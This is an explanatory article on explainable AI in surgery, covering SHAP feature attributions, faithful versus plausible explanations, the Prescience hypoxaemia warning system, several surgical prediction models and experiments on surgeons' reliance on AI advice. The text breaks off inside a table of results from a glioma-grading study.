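# Explanations for AI recommendations in surgery and how reliable they are

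## What it means to give a surgeon a reason

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Surgeons have had one kind for years, the risk calculator, which estimates the chance of a complication from the age, diagnoses and test results that someone types in. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from large numbers of past cases. These systems can use far more information, including whole medical records and live video from inside the body, but their rules are often too many and too complex for anyone to follow. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to provide reasons for what these systems recommend.

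Surgeons have a practical interest in the reasons behind an AI's recommendation. They can question a colleague who gives them advice, and they are responsible for what happens if the advice is bad. People also tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. Proponents of explainable AI in medicine hope that stated reasons will lead to appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

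### Where the advice comes in

In surgery, AI is used most often to estimate risk before an operation. *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) describes MySurgeryRisk, a University of Florida system that uses a patient's electronic record to compute the risk of nine complications, including sepsis, kidney injury and death within 30 days. AI is used much less often to choose the treatment itself. In lung cancer, for instance, regulators have approved no AI tool to determine a patient's treatment, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026).

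Guidance during the operation is newer. Eydis (2026), in *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a navigation system for keyhole joint surgery that lays a 3D model of the patient's anatomy over the live video. In May 2026, surgeons at a London hospital removed a brain tumour with AI guidance, which TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) presented as a first. Other products do less than their publicity might suggest. *A new era for surgery with real-time AI* (2026), from the device maker Medtronic, announced the company's first real-time application for robotic surgery, which alerts the surgeon when an instrument leaves the camera's view. Finally, AI advice reaches surgeons after the operation, through review software that Medtronic also sells. The company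 says its wider platform is in more than 1,500 operating rooms.

Most surgeons still operate without AI tools. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 surgeons, of whom 79.2% said they never used AI tools during surgery. Recruitment began at a course on minimally invasive techniques, which probably attracted enthusiasts, so the true share of non-users may well be higher. *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery* (Lünse, Wisotzky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 323 surgeons at university hospitals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, fewer than one in eleven of those invited. Of these, 58.5% used AI occasionally and 28.2% regularly, but mainly for speech recognition and chatbots, and they used the chatbots most often for scientific writing.

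AI devices cleared in the US are similarly unevenly distributed. By July 2025 the FDA had cleared 1,247 AI-enabled devices, including 956 in radiology and 6 in general surgery, according to *Technological Advances in Intra-Operative Navigation*. Orthopaedics has more than general surgery. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Lee, Jay and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 devices with orthopaedic uses as of February 2025.

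### Four meanings of "why"

Mrs Alder, an invented patient, is 72 and has colon cancer. Her surgeon plans to remove the diseased section and join the two remaining ends. A risk model estimates a 24% chance that the join will leak, which is high, and the surgeon asks why.

One kind of reason describes how the software produced its score. A feature attribution does this by giving each input a share of the credit for the output; the best-known method, SHAP, divides the credit by a rule from game theory. Three entries in Mrs Alder's record raised her score: a low level of albumin (a protein in the blood), the steroid tablets she takes for arthritis, and a booking in operating theatre 6. The theatre raised it because this hospital sends its emergencies there, emergency patients have more leaks, and the model's rules reflect this pattern. Mrs Alder is not an emergency patient, and is in theatre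 6 only because of a scheduling clash.

A list of the factors that changed the model's score is a poor guide to what the surgeon should treat, because those factors may not cause leaks. Poor blood supply to the ends of the bowel, tension on the join, or slow healing under steroids could cause one. Moving Mrs Alder to theatre 2 would lower her score without improving the condition of her bowel. Even the albumin is ambiguous, since a low level often accompanies poor nutrition or inflammation. An infusion that corrected the blood result might improve the score without treating the underlying problem.

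Neither answer justifies the operation. The case for operating is that the tumour is narrowing the bowel and will probably block it, that scans show no spread, and that Mrs Alder would rather accept the risk now than wait. Her surgeon might go ahead despite the 24%, or avoid the risk of a leak by making no join and bringing the bowel out through the skin as a stoma. The score is one item in that reasoning, and the model does not include Mrs Alder's feelings about living with a stoma, which could decide the question.

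Why anyone should trust the model is a separate question, and it can't be answered from Mrs Alder's record. The evidence has to come from other patients. We need to know whether roughly 24 in every 100 patients who scored about 24% had a leak, and whether this held in hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. *Unveiling the Algorithm* (Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025), a review of explainable AI in surgery, points out that a model can be perfectly transparent and still be biased or poorly validated, and that a rigorously tested model may deserve reliance even if its explanations are coarse.

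There is little evidence on whether AI tools improve patients' outcomes or change surgeons' decisions. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, researchers had evaluated 3 on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). *Critical appraisal of Artificial Intelligence and deep-learning tools for intraoperative neurosurgery* (Patel, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found mostly small, single-centre studies of AI used during brain surgery, and few trials of its effect on surgeons' decisions.

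### Black boxes, readable models and explanations after the fact

A black-box model is one that nobody, including its makers, can follow from input to output. Large neural networks are the usual example, because their output depends on very many numerical settings, none of which means anything by itself. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its rules and apply them. It might add three points for an emergency, two for steroids and one for age over 70, then look up the total in a table. If Mrs Alder's model had been interpretable, her surgeon would have seen theatre 6 among the rules and known to discount it.

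When the model is a black box, the surgeon has only a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself in words. It can be a list of weighted inputs or a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that counted most. Some methods retrieve similar past patients. Another method, LIME, builds a simple model that imitates the large one for inputs close to a single patient's. Lopes and colleagues warn that slight changes to the input can change LIME's results.

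The field's vocabulary is unsettled. *Can surgeons trust AI?* (Brandenburg, Müller-Stich et al., 2025) defines interpretability as the extent to which people can be helped to understand a model. By that definition, a black box with a good heatmap attached would have some interpretability, although it has none in the stricter sense.

### Faithful and plausible

A post-hoc explanation comes from a second piece of software that describes how the first reached its output, and the description can be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, and plausible if a clinician finds it convincing. It can have either property without the other, as in the example of Mrs Alder's 24%.

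If albumin and steroids drove the score and the screen lists them, the explanation is both faithful and plausible. If theatre 6 drove the score and the screen lists it, the explanation is faithful but implausible. That explanation is still useful, because a ridiculous reason gives the surgeon good grounds to doubt the score. An explanation can also be neither faithful nor plausible. If the screen lists Mrs Alder's postcode, which had no effect on the score, the surgeon dismisses the explanation and perhaps a sound warning with it.

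An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Theatre 6 drove the score, but the screen lists albumin and steroids. Any bowel surgeon knows that malnourished patients and patients on steroids heal badly, so the surgeon believes the 24%, and Mrs Alder wakes up with a stoma that she may not have needed. Her surgeon saw the same screen as in the harmless case and could not use clinical knowledge to tell the two apart. Somebody has to test the explanation against the model, for example by changing the theatre number and checking whether the score changes.

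A faithful explanation does not guarantee a correct prediction. A model can use a patient's albumin level to predict that the join will not heal, and the explanation can be correct that the prediction was based on albumin, but the join can still heal.

### What surgeons ask for

Davidson and colleagues showed an early version of MySurgeryRisk to 20 surgeons and anaesthetists at the hospital whose records were used to train it. Each of the 11 sessions began with a sample case and a discussion of how the doctors would handle it unaided. The doctors' requests covered all four meanings of "why", and they often moved from one meaning to another without signalling the change.

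The doctors wanted to know how the model worked, including which variables went into a score, how much each one weighed, and what the system did with a cholesterol result more than a year old. Some also had questions about causes. One surgeon wanted the inputs in order to find things to modify before operating, and another participant asked what would happen if the patient stopped smoking. Switching "smoker" to "non-smoker" on the screen shows how the score responds, which is the effect of quitting only if the model has captured cause as well as correlation. Many of the doctors wanted a feature that let them try out such changes, but it would invite them to confuse a change in the score with the effect of treating the patient differently.

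The surgeons did not want the software's opinion on whether to operate. "That feels icky to me," said one. Another objection was that the training data covered only patients who had undergone surgery, so the model could not show how patients fared without it. Several participants already relied on a calculator from the American College of Surgeons whose workings they could not see. One surgeon recalled reading the validation papers and concluding, "okay, fine, I'll use this black box." Published evidence gave that surgeon the confidence that explanations are supposed to provide, though the same surgeon added that a better understanding of the inputs would make a new tool easier to trust.

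Lünse and colleagues found a similar order of priorities in their much larger group. When asked what routine use of AI would require, 76.2% of respondents chose reliability and 58.5% chose transparency in decision-making. The surgeons whom Badaloni and colleagues surveyed also seemed to value anatomy recognition more than decision-making guidance, rating their usefulness at 4.57 and 3.51 out of 5, respectively.

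*Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of explanations. In the study, 47 neurosurgeons viewed a still image from an operation on the pituitary gland, which lies close to the carotid arteries. An AI had outlined the important structures in the image. The surgeons saw five kinds of explanation with the outlines, one at a time, and rated each on measures such as satisfaction, detail and usefulness.

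| Explanation shown | What it tells the surgeon | Mean rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How sure the model is, area by area | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | How sure the model is of each structure, as a percentage | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the view resembles the training images | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | The two most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map (a heatmap) | Which regions counted most for the model | 3.62 |

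When the surgeons ranked the displays, neither the saliency map nor the nearest neighbours did significantly better than bare outlines without an explanation. One complaint about the saliency map was that it highlighted the obvious borders rather than the transitional areas, where a slip does the most harm. These surgeons valued a signal of when to be careful, but they still had to decide how much certainty was enough. One asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?"

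Khan and colleagues had drawn the displays by hand in graphics software, with invented values. This was a reasonable way to compare designs, but the ratings measure only plausibility, because there was no computation for the explanations to be faithful to. The surgeons still gave the certainty map 4.32 out of 5 for showing how accurate the AI's prediction was. Khan and colleagues point out that real certainty figures, if they are fast enough for live surgery, reflect how ambiguous a scene is to the model, not how familiar it is. A model may therefore be confidently wrong about anatomy unlike anything in its training data.

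### What the reviews of 2025 promise

Surgical writers expect a lot from explainable AI. Brandenburg and colleagues call it "inevitable" if AI is to become an integral part of surgical care, and expect it to build trust over time by letting surgeons voice doubts about particular recommendations. Lopes and colleagues call it a prerequisite for responsible innovation. They expect it to expose bias, improve consent, train residents, give surgeons a defence in court and help with legal duties to explain, which vary by jurisdiction.

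Both reviews also contain cautions that are in tension with the promises. Brandenburg and colleagues acknowledge that healthcare, and surgery in particular, has made little concrete use of AI so far. Lopes and colleagues deny that explanations are a "magic bullet" for trust, note that SHAP is too slow for much real-time work, and cite a finding that only 45% of surgical AI models had high-quality validation.

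Some of the promises made for explanations depend on confusing different meanings of "why". Lopes and colleagues imagine a model that predicts pneumonia after surgery, with an explanation that picks out smoking history, lung function and length of operation so that the team can tailor the patient's care. That works if those inputs are causes that the team can change, but Theatre 6 would also have appeared on such a list. Their example of bias is stronger because the fault lay in the model, and a faithful explanation can show what influenced the model's output. They report that a SHAP analysis of one surgical risk model showed that Black patients were receiving lower priority for planned operations because of factors such as incomplete laboratory work and late referral, with no physiological difference to account for it.

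The most important benefit that explanations promise during surgery is protection against bad advice. Lopes and colleagues argue that surgeons who receive an output without an explanation may either distrust it or defer to it. But a plausible explanation can also encourage deference, especially when it matches the reason the surgeon would have given. Finding out whether explanations protect surgeons from bad advice or make them more likely to follow it requires an experiment in which some of the advice is wrong. The paper by Brandenburg and colleagues is a short guide to methods and does not include such an experiment.

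## Prescience: listing the risk factors behind an alarm during surgery

One early test of explained warnings with practising doctors was in anaesthesia. During an operation, the anaesthetist watches a pulse oximeter, a sensor that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The oximeter shows a drop in oxygen only after it has begun. Low blood oxygen, or hypoxaemia, can disturb the heart's rhythm, deprive the brain of oxygen and impair wound healing. A few minutes' notice would give the anaesthetist time to prevent it.

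*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) described Prescience, a system designed to warn of hypoxemia before it happens and to list the factors behind each warning. The work appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering in 2018. The team included the list because doctors had asked for it. In a University of Washington news release, senior author Su-In Lee recalled anaesthetists telling the team, "We are not really satisfied with just a prediction. We want to know why."

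Anaesthetists would respond to a warning by adjusting the ventilator or the drugs, so Prescience affects a surgeon's choices only indirectly. But its method of assigning each input a share of the credit for a prediction, now known as SHAP, has become common in surgical research, and the problems with its lists of risk factors apply there too.

### The data, the model and the display

Lundberg and colleagues used the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals between May 2012 and June 2014. The records included minute-by-minute readings from the monitors and the ventilator, drug doses, laboratory results, typed notes and basic facts such as age and weight. The team derived 3,905 inputs from these records for each moment of an operation. Many were different summaries of the same reading, such as its average over the last few seconds or minutes. The team counted an oxygen saturation of 92%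 or lower as hypoxaemia.

Prescience used two gradient boosting machines. One was used before the operation and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia at any point during it. The other was used during the operation and estimated the risk in the next five minutes. A gradient boosting machine builds a small decision tree of yes-or-no questions, then a second tree to correct the errors of the first, and so on. The model used during surgery added up the outputs of 1,242 trees, each up to six questions deep, which is too many for a person to follow.

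Using a complex model helped more during surgery than before it. With about 8 million recorded moments to learn from, the real-time model clearly outperformed simpler methods. The preoperative model had only about 42,000 cases and did little better than a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. Before surgery, a model with rules a person can follow, like those of the surgical risk calculator POTTER, might have worked nearly as well.

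The display showed each warning as a bar divided into coloured segments, purple for factors that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it. In one example, the patient was 57, with liver cancer and a body mass index (BMI) of 34. Prescience put the odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes at 2.4 times the typical level. This was the product of four numbers: 1.9 for high BMI, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the amount of gas in each breath), 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else together. Lundberg and colleagues hoped that the list would direct anaesthetists' attention to factors they could change during the operation, such as tidal volume, unlike BMI.

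### The test with five anaesthetists

The team replayed recorded operations on a web page to five practising anaesthetists, who estimated how each patient's risk compared with normal. The test called for 198 estimates from preoperative information and 523 from moments during surgery. Three anaesthetists had help from Prescience on about half the cases, and the other two had it on the rest. This let the team compare aided and unaided judgements of the same cases without showing anyone a case twice.

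The moments during surgery were chosen to be difficult. Saturation had been at 95% or above for ten minutes, so the oximeter gave little sign of trouble, but in about a third of cases saturation then fell to 92% or lower within five minutes. Lundberg and colleagues scored the estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the anaesthetist rated a case that led to hypoxaemia as riskier than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

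| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvement was large and statistically significant in both tasks. However, the significance tests resampled the cases, and five anaesthetists are too few to show how much the results would vary among doctors in general.

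A more serious limitation is that nobody saw the risk figure without the explanation. The anaesthetists had either no help or both the figure and the list of factors, so the figure alone could account for all of the benefit. Prescience's own estimates scored higher than those of the anaesthetists who saw them, so a doctor who copied the figure and ignored the reasons would have done better than the group did on average. Lundberg and colleagues noted that when the anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations didn't prevent these errors, but without a group that saw only the figure, we can't tell whether they made the doctors' corrections better or worse.

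Later experiments included the missing comparison between advice with and without an explanation. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for surgery before and after receiving advice from a decision support system. The advice came alone, with a SHAP explanation, or with an explanation in clinical terms. Acceptance was highest with the clinical explanation. But acceptance measures persuasion, and it rises when doctors follow bad advice as well as good. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding a list of the most important inputs did not significantly increase doctors' adherence compared with the AI's suggestion alone. Several participants said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible.

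### From 15% to 30%

The best-known claim about Prescience is that it could double the share of hypoxaemic events that anaesthetists anticipate, from 15% to 30%. Lundberg and colleagues assumed that doctors anticipate 15% of events while saturation is still at 95% or above, and estimated from the replay test what the same doctors would achieve with help. Neither percentage was measured in an operating theatre. They applied the difference to the 30 million operations performed in the United States each year and calculated that doctors would anticipate about 2.4 million more events. That figure implies about 16 million hypoxaemic events a year, or roughly one for every two operations.

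The university's news release went further, saying that Prescience could help anaesthetists "anticipate and prevent" 2.4 million more cases, although the test used recordings and so couldn't show whether Prescience helped prevent any. The release also described the gains in AUC, 0.16 and 0.12, as improvements of 16 and 12 percent in the doctors' ability to predict risk correctly. *"Prescience" interpretable machine-learning system for predicting complications during surgery*, from the university's Allen School of computer science, was more careful. It said that the researchers had extrapolated the 30% figure, and it called the events "potentially prevented".

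The replay test also does not show how often Prescience would raise false alarms in practice. A third of the test moments came just before a fall in oxygen, but such moments are much rarer in ordinary surgery. The rarer they are, the more false alarms there will be for each true one, and the AUC does not reflect this. An anaesthetist who hears too many false alarms may stop paying attention to them.

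### What became of Prescience

In 2018 the University of Washington said that Prescience "isn't quite ready" for operating rooms, and that the team planned to improve it and its interface. Lundberg and colleagues had also called for trials during live operations. Research on predicting hypoxemia still relies largely on old records. In *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2026) used past cases to develop a model for children, then tested it on data from outside the original set. By contrast, the Hypotension Prediction Index, a comparable alarm for low blood pressure, has been tested in trials with patients.

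The method of explanation spread much further than Prescience itself. Lundberg and Lee described it in general form in 2017 as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). According to the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, researchers in cardiac surgery now routinely report SHAP results, for instance to identify what contributed most to a prediction of death or kidney injury. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies that tested explanations of clinical decision support on people. More than 80% of the studies used post-hoc methods that, like SHAP, can be applied to any model.

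### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP treats a prediction as something its inputs produce together and calculates how much each input contributed. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had already solved this problem for games in which players earn something together. His method is to add the players one at a time, record how much each changes the total, and average each player's changes over every possible order of joining.

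The share of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that does not include *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. f(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* is added to S. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders of the inputs in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before *i*. Σ means adding up the results for every possible S.

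Suppose, with invented figures, that a model puts the typical patient's risk of hypoxaemia at 5%. The estimate rises to 9% if the model is told only that the patient is obese, to 15% if it is told only that oxygen saturation is somewhat low, and to 25% if it is told both. The two facts can be added in either order, and each order counts for half.

| Order of joining | Credit to obesity | Credit to low saturation |
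|---|---|---|
| Obesity first | 9 − 5 = 4 points | 25 − 9 = 16 points |
| Low saturation first | 25 − 15 = 10 points | 15 − 5 = 10 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 points | 13 points |

The shares of 7 and 13 points add up to the 20-point rise from 5% to 25%. Shapley proved that only this way of dividing the credit satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total change in the prediction. Inputs that have the same effect in every combination must receive equal shares, and an input that never changes the prediction must receive nothing. When two models are added together, each input's share must equal the sum of its shares in the two models.

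Even in this simple case, an anaesthetist could easily misread the list. If saturation returned to normal, the estimate would drop by 16 points, from 25% to 9%, rather than by the 13 points listed beside low saturation. Obesity and low saturation together raise the estimate by 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley rule assigns half of this excess to each.

Whether there is an excess depends on the scale. Prescience divided the credit on a logarithmic scale of odds, so the factors on its display multiplied. The patient in the example has 6.3 times the typical odds, which is the product of 1.88 for obesity and 3.36 for low saturation. Obesity multiplies the odds by almost the same amount whether or not saturation is low, so on this scale the two no longer appear to make each other worse.

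### Where the list misleads

Correlated inputs distort the shares. Suppose the record in the example contains obesity twice, as BMI and as a waist measurement, and the model responds the same way to either or both. The Shapley values become 3 points for BMI, 3 for waist and 14 for low saturation. The patient and the prediction are the same, but one point has moved from obesity to saturation, and the list now shows two minor factors instead of one substantial one. Lundberg and colleagues reduced this problem by treating all the summaries of a single reading as one input. That does not help when different readings carry the same information, as many do in a patient under anaesthesia.

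The shares also depend on the baseline, the patient the model uses for comparison. In a unit that operates only on obese patients, the natural baseline would be a patient with a 9% risk. The rise to 25% would then be 16 points, all credited to low saturation, and the explanation would no longer include obesity. Prescience used 20 representative records to stand for all its patients. This was a reasonable choice, but an anaesthetist looking at the bar could not tell what a different baseline would have shown.

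Nobody can calculate the values exactly for a model with many inputs, because even forty inputs form more than a trillion combinations. Prescience therefore evaluated the combinations with the most weight and estimated the values from those. It also needed predictions with some inputs missing, which the model was not built to make, so it filled each gap with values from the representative records. This can combine one patient's body weight with another's breathing, and the resulting patient may be unlike any in the model's training data.

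Lundberg and colleagues obtained stable approximations of the Shapley values in under five seconds, which is fast enough for a warning about the next five minutes. They also tested the explanations against the model by replacing one input with typical values and measuring how much the prediction changed. The results agreed well with the Shapley values for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² = 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) and for the oxygen concentration in the inhaled gas (R² = 0.81). This is evidence that the explanations were faithful to the model, at least for those two inputs.

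### From "moved the model" to "caused the outcome"

Even a perfectly calculated Shapley value describes the model, not the patient. This distinction is easily lost; for example, the systematic review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes Prescience as providing "information on the probable causes" of hypoxaemia.

Some of the factors that mattered to Prescience were clearly not causes. One important input to its preoperative predictions was which of the two hospitals the patient was in. One hospital was a major trauma centre, whose injured patients were more prone to hypoxaemia, so the hospital had the same role as theatre 6 in the example of Mrs Alder. Anaesthetists ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth among the things they considered before an operation, but neither was important to the model, because the hospitals' records did not capture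 them well.

Oxygen settings are a more dangerous example. Prescience's estimate of risk rose when the patient inhaled gas with less than 40% oxygen, which makes physiological sense. It also rose at high concentrations. Lundberg and colleagues suggested that the patients' underlying risk might explain this, presumably because anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients they are already worried about. An anaesthetist who read "high oxygen" as a cause of the risk would reduce the oxygen for a patient who needed it.

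A factor can also have several possible causes that call for different responses. Low exhaled carbon dioxide raised the predicted risk, and Lundberg and colleagues' explanations included chronic lung disease, a blocked airway, too little ventilation and too much. The display could draw attention to the reading, but the anaesthetist still had to diagnose the cause. Sometimes there may be no useful factor to list. The strongest predictor during surgery was recent oxygen saturation, and *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning* (2017) describes a system that used only this measurement and reportedly predicted hypoxaemia at least as well as anaesthetists. A faithful explanation of its warnings would list only the oxygen level, which would not help the anaesthetist decide what to do.

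Prescience learned from the records of patients who had anaesthetists looking after them, so it estimated the risk of hypoxaemia under normal care. If anaesthetists nearly always step in when they see a certain pattern, patients with that pattern will rarely become hypoxaemic in the data, and the model will rate their risk as low even though they need the intervention. Lundberg and colleagues argued that the list of factors helps because it lets anaesthetists see when a score depends on their own actions. That is a sensible use of a faithful explanation, but they did not test it separately.

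The paper's claim about prevention was less cautious. About 20% of the credit for Prescience's predictions went to drugs and settings that anaesthetists control, and the paper inferred that a large portion of the predicted events may be preventable. But the 20% is only a share of the credit within the model. Finding out how many events anaesthetists could prevent by changing those drugs and settings would require an experiment in which they changed them.

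### A model of what eye surgeons choose

Prescience had the advantage of being trained on what happened to patients, whereas many models that recommend an operation are trained on what surgeons decided. *Explainable Machine Learning Approach as a Tool to Understand Factors* (Yoo, Ryu and colleagues, 2020) describes one such model for laser eye surgery. The options include LASIK, in which the surgeon reshapes the cornea under a flap; SMILE, which removes a thin piece of tissue through a small incision; and LASEK, which treats the surface. The model could also advise against surgery. It matched the experts' decision in 78.9% of cases in the external validation set, and the researchers used SHAP to show which measurements influenced its choice.

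The model's task was to reproduce experts' decisions, so the SHAP values explain why it predicted that an expert would choose LASIK. They are not evidence that the patient would see better after LASIK than after SMILE. Likewise, the 78.9% is how often the model agreed with the surgeon. When they disagreed, the study counted the model as wrong, regardless of which operation would have turned out better.

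Li, Li and colleagues (2026) state this limitation explicitly in *Incremental contribution of Corvis ST dynamic biomechanical parameters*, which describes a more recent model of the same type. They used data on 763 eyes of 395 patients at a hospital in Chongqing, and the model agreed with the clinicians' choice in 78.4% of the eyes set aside for testing. The SHAP results showed that measurements of the patient's prescription contributed most, followed by the shape and thickness of the cornea. These results largely match the hospital's own guidelines for selecting operations. Its surgeons generally consider LASIK or SMILE only if the cornea is at least 480 micrometres thick at its thinnest point, and prefer an implanted lens for very short-sighted patients.

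The model had no information on several other influences that Li and colleagues list, including treatment cost, available equipment, and the preferences of surgeons and patients. If a patient chose the cheaper of two suitable operations, the explanation would still attribute the choice to the cornea. The explanation could be faithful to the model and plausible to any eye surgeon but still omit the actual reason.

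*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Laser-Assisted Refractive Surgery*, a review, suggests that tools for selecting patients and treatments could be especially helpful in centres that train or employ novice surgeons, with a senior surgeon verifying the recommendation. If a tool has learned from experienced surgeons' decisions, its explanations could show a novice how those surgeons weigh the measurements. But if they share a bad habit, the model will reproduce it, the SHAP explanation will make it look justified, and the senior surgeon who checks the recommendation may well have the same habit.

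### Prostate surgery in Bonn

Klein, Heuser and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals key surgical parameters*, applied SHAP to the records of 326 men who had their cancerous prostates removed in Bonn between 2015 and 2020, 224 with a robot and 102 by open surgery. The team trained four kinds of model to predict twelve outcomes from information available before the operation, then calculated how much each input contributed to the models' accuracy across the whole group. This version of SHAP did not explain the prediction for any individual man.

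The clearest example of an association without causation is the prediction of the cancer's grade, which pathologists determine after the operation by examining the prostate. The grade from the earlier biopsy was the best predictor, with 18.5% of the credit, and the surgeon's plan to spare the nerves that control erections had nearly as much, at 17.3%. Sparing a nerve cannot make a tumour less aggressive. Surgeons plan to spare the nerves when the scans, biopsy and blood tests suggest a less dangerous cancer, and the model used the plan as a summary of that judgement. Klein and colleagues make this point and warn against reading the result as an effect of the surgery.

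The choice of robotic or open surgery was the dominant factor in predicting several other outcomes. It accounted for more than 78% of the contributions to predicting how long a man kept his urinary catheter. Klein and colleagues call this finding largely structural, since the hospital follows different catheter protocols after the two operations. The percentage is also a share of a poor prediction. The team scaled the contributions for each outcome to add up to 100% regardless of the prediction's accuracy, and the models for catheter time generally explained less than 20% of the variation among patients.

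For blood loss, the type of surgery received 49.2% of the credit. A causal effect is more credible here, because randomised trials and other studies have also found less blood loss with the robot. The Bonn data could not have established this effect, since the men who had robotic surgery were older and had a different mix of tumour grades, so the input "robot" also carried information about age and grade. Klein and colleagues also caution that their approximation replaced missing inputs with a fixed placeholder, which may have created combinations that never occur in real patients.

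Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A man's haemoglobin level before surgery was an influential predictor of how far it fell afterwards. Unlike age, a low level can be treated, and Klein and colleagues at one point call haemoglobin before surgery a "key modifiable risk factor". But this link doesn't show whether treatment helps. Some connection is inevitable because the fall is measured from the starting level, and anaemia before an operation may also be a sign of other illness. To find out, researchers would have to treat some patients and compare them with others. Klein and colleagues write that their findings should not guide clinical decisions until prospective studies have confirmed them.

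## Heatmaps for neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

Explanations are supposed to help surgeons reject bad advice, and surgeons do seem to need the help. In an experiment published in Surgical Endoscopy, Morais and colleagues (2026) showed 19 surgeons images from operations with a suggested incision drawn over them. The surgeons accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions and 60.6% of the incorrect ones (43 of 71), according to a newsletter summary, STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026). They had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad, but their judgement was a weak safeguard against a cut in the wrong place.

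The surgeons worked from still frames, so they couldn't move the camera or pull tissue aside to check what lay beneath, as they could in real surgery. The suggestions came from a mock AI, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real product. The surgeons also saw no explanations, so the experiment showed the problem but didn't test whether explanations would help.

An acceptance rate also includes mistakes that the surgeons would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who could see the AI's wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the software hid its wrong suggestion, doctors still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

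A stricter measure of automation bias counts only cases where wrong advice leads someone to abandon a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) used this measure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall, but the rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement was 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

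AI advice overlaid on the surgical image can help as well as harm. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a pilot study of gallbladder removal, trainees who used a real AI system chose safer points to start cutting. In one video from *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons without an advanced qualification in keyhole surgery recognised an injury more often when AI highlighted the anatomy. Qualified surgeons recognised it less often, 70.4% with the highlighting against 84.6% without, although the difference among qualified surgeons could be due to chance.

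Neither study tested whether a reason helps a surgeon decide when to follow the advice. A Canadian experiment with brain scans did.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and 25 scans

A glioma is a tumour that grows from the brain's supporting cells. Glioblastoma, or grade IV glioma, is the most aggressive kind. A surgeon who suspects a glioblastoma from a scan may plan to remove as much of it as possible, but may prefer a biopsy or monitoring if the tumour looks less aggressive. The grade is a diagnosis, but it directly affects the decision whether to operate.

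In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 12 fully qualified neurosurgeons, 2 fellows and 21 residents. They asked each participant to decide from MRI scans whether each of 25 patients had a glioblastoma or a grade II or III glioma. The AI, a neural network the team had trained on a public collection of scans, graded 22 of the 25 tumours correctly (88%). Because 18 of the patients had glioblastoma, someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 72%.

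The neurosurgeons graded each scan without the AI, again after seeing its prediction, and a third time after seeing a heatmap. They also rated how well the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement.

| Share of correct grades | Neurosurgeon alone | With AI prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| All 759 judgements counted equally | 82.5% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
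| When the AI was right (670 judgements) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| When the AI was wrong (89 judgements) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

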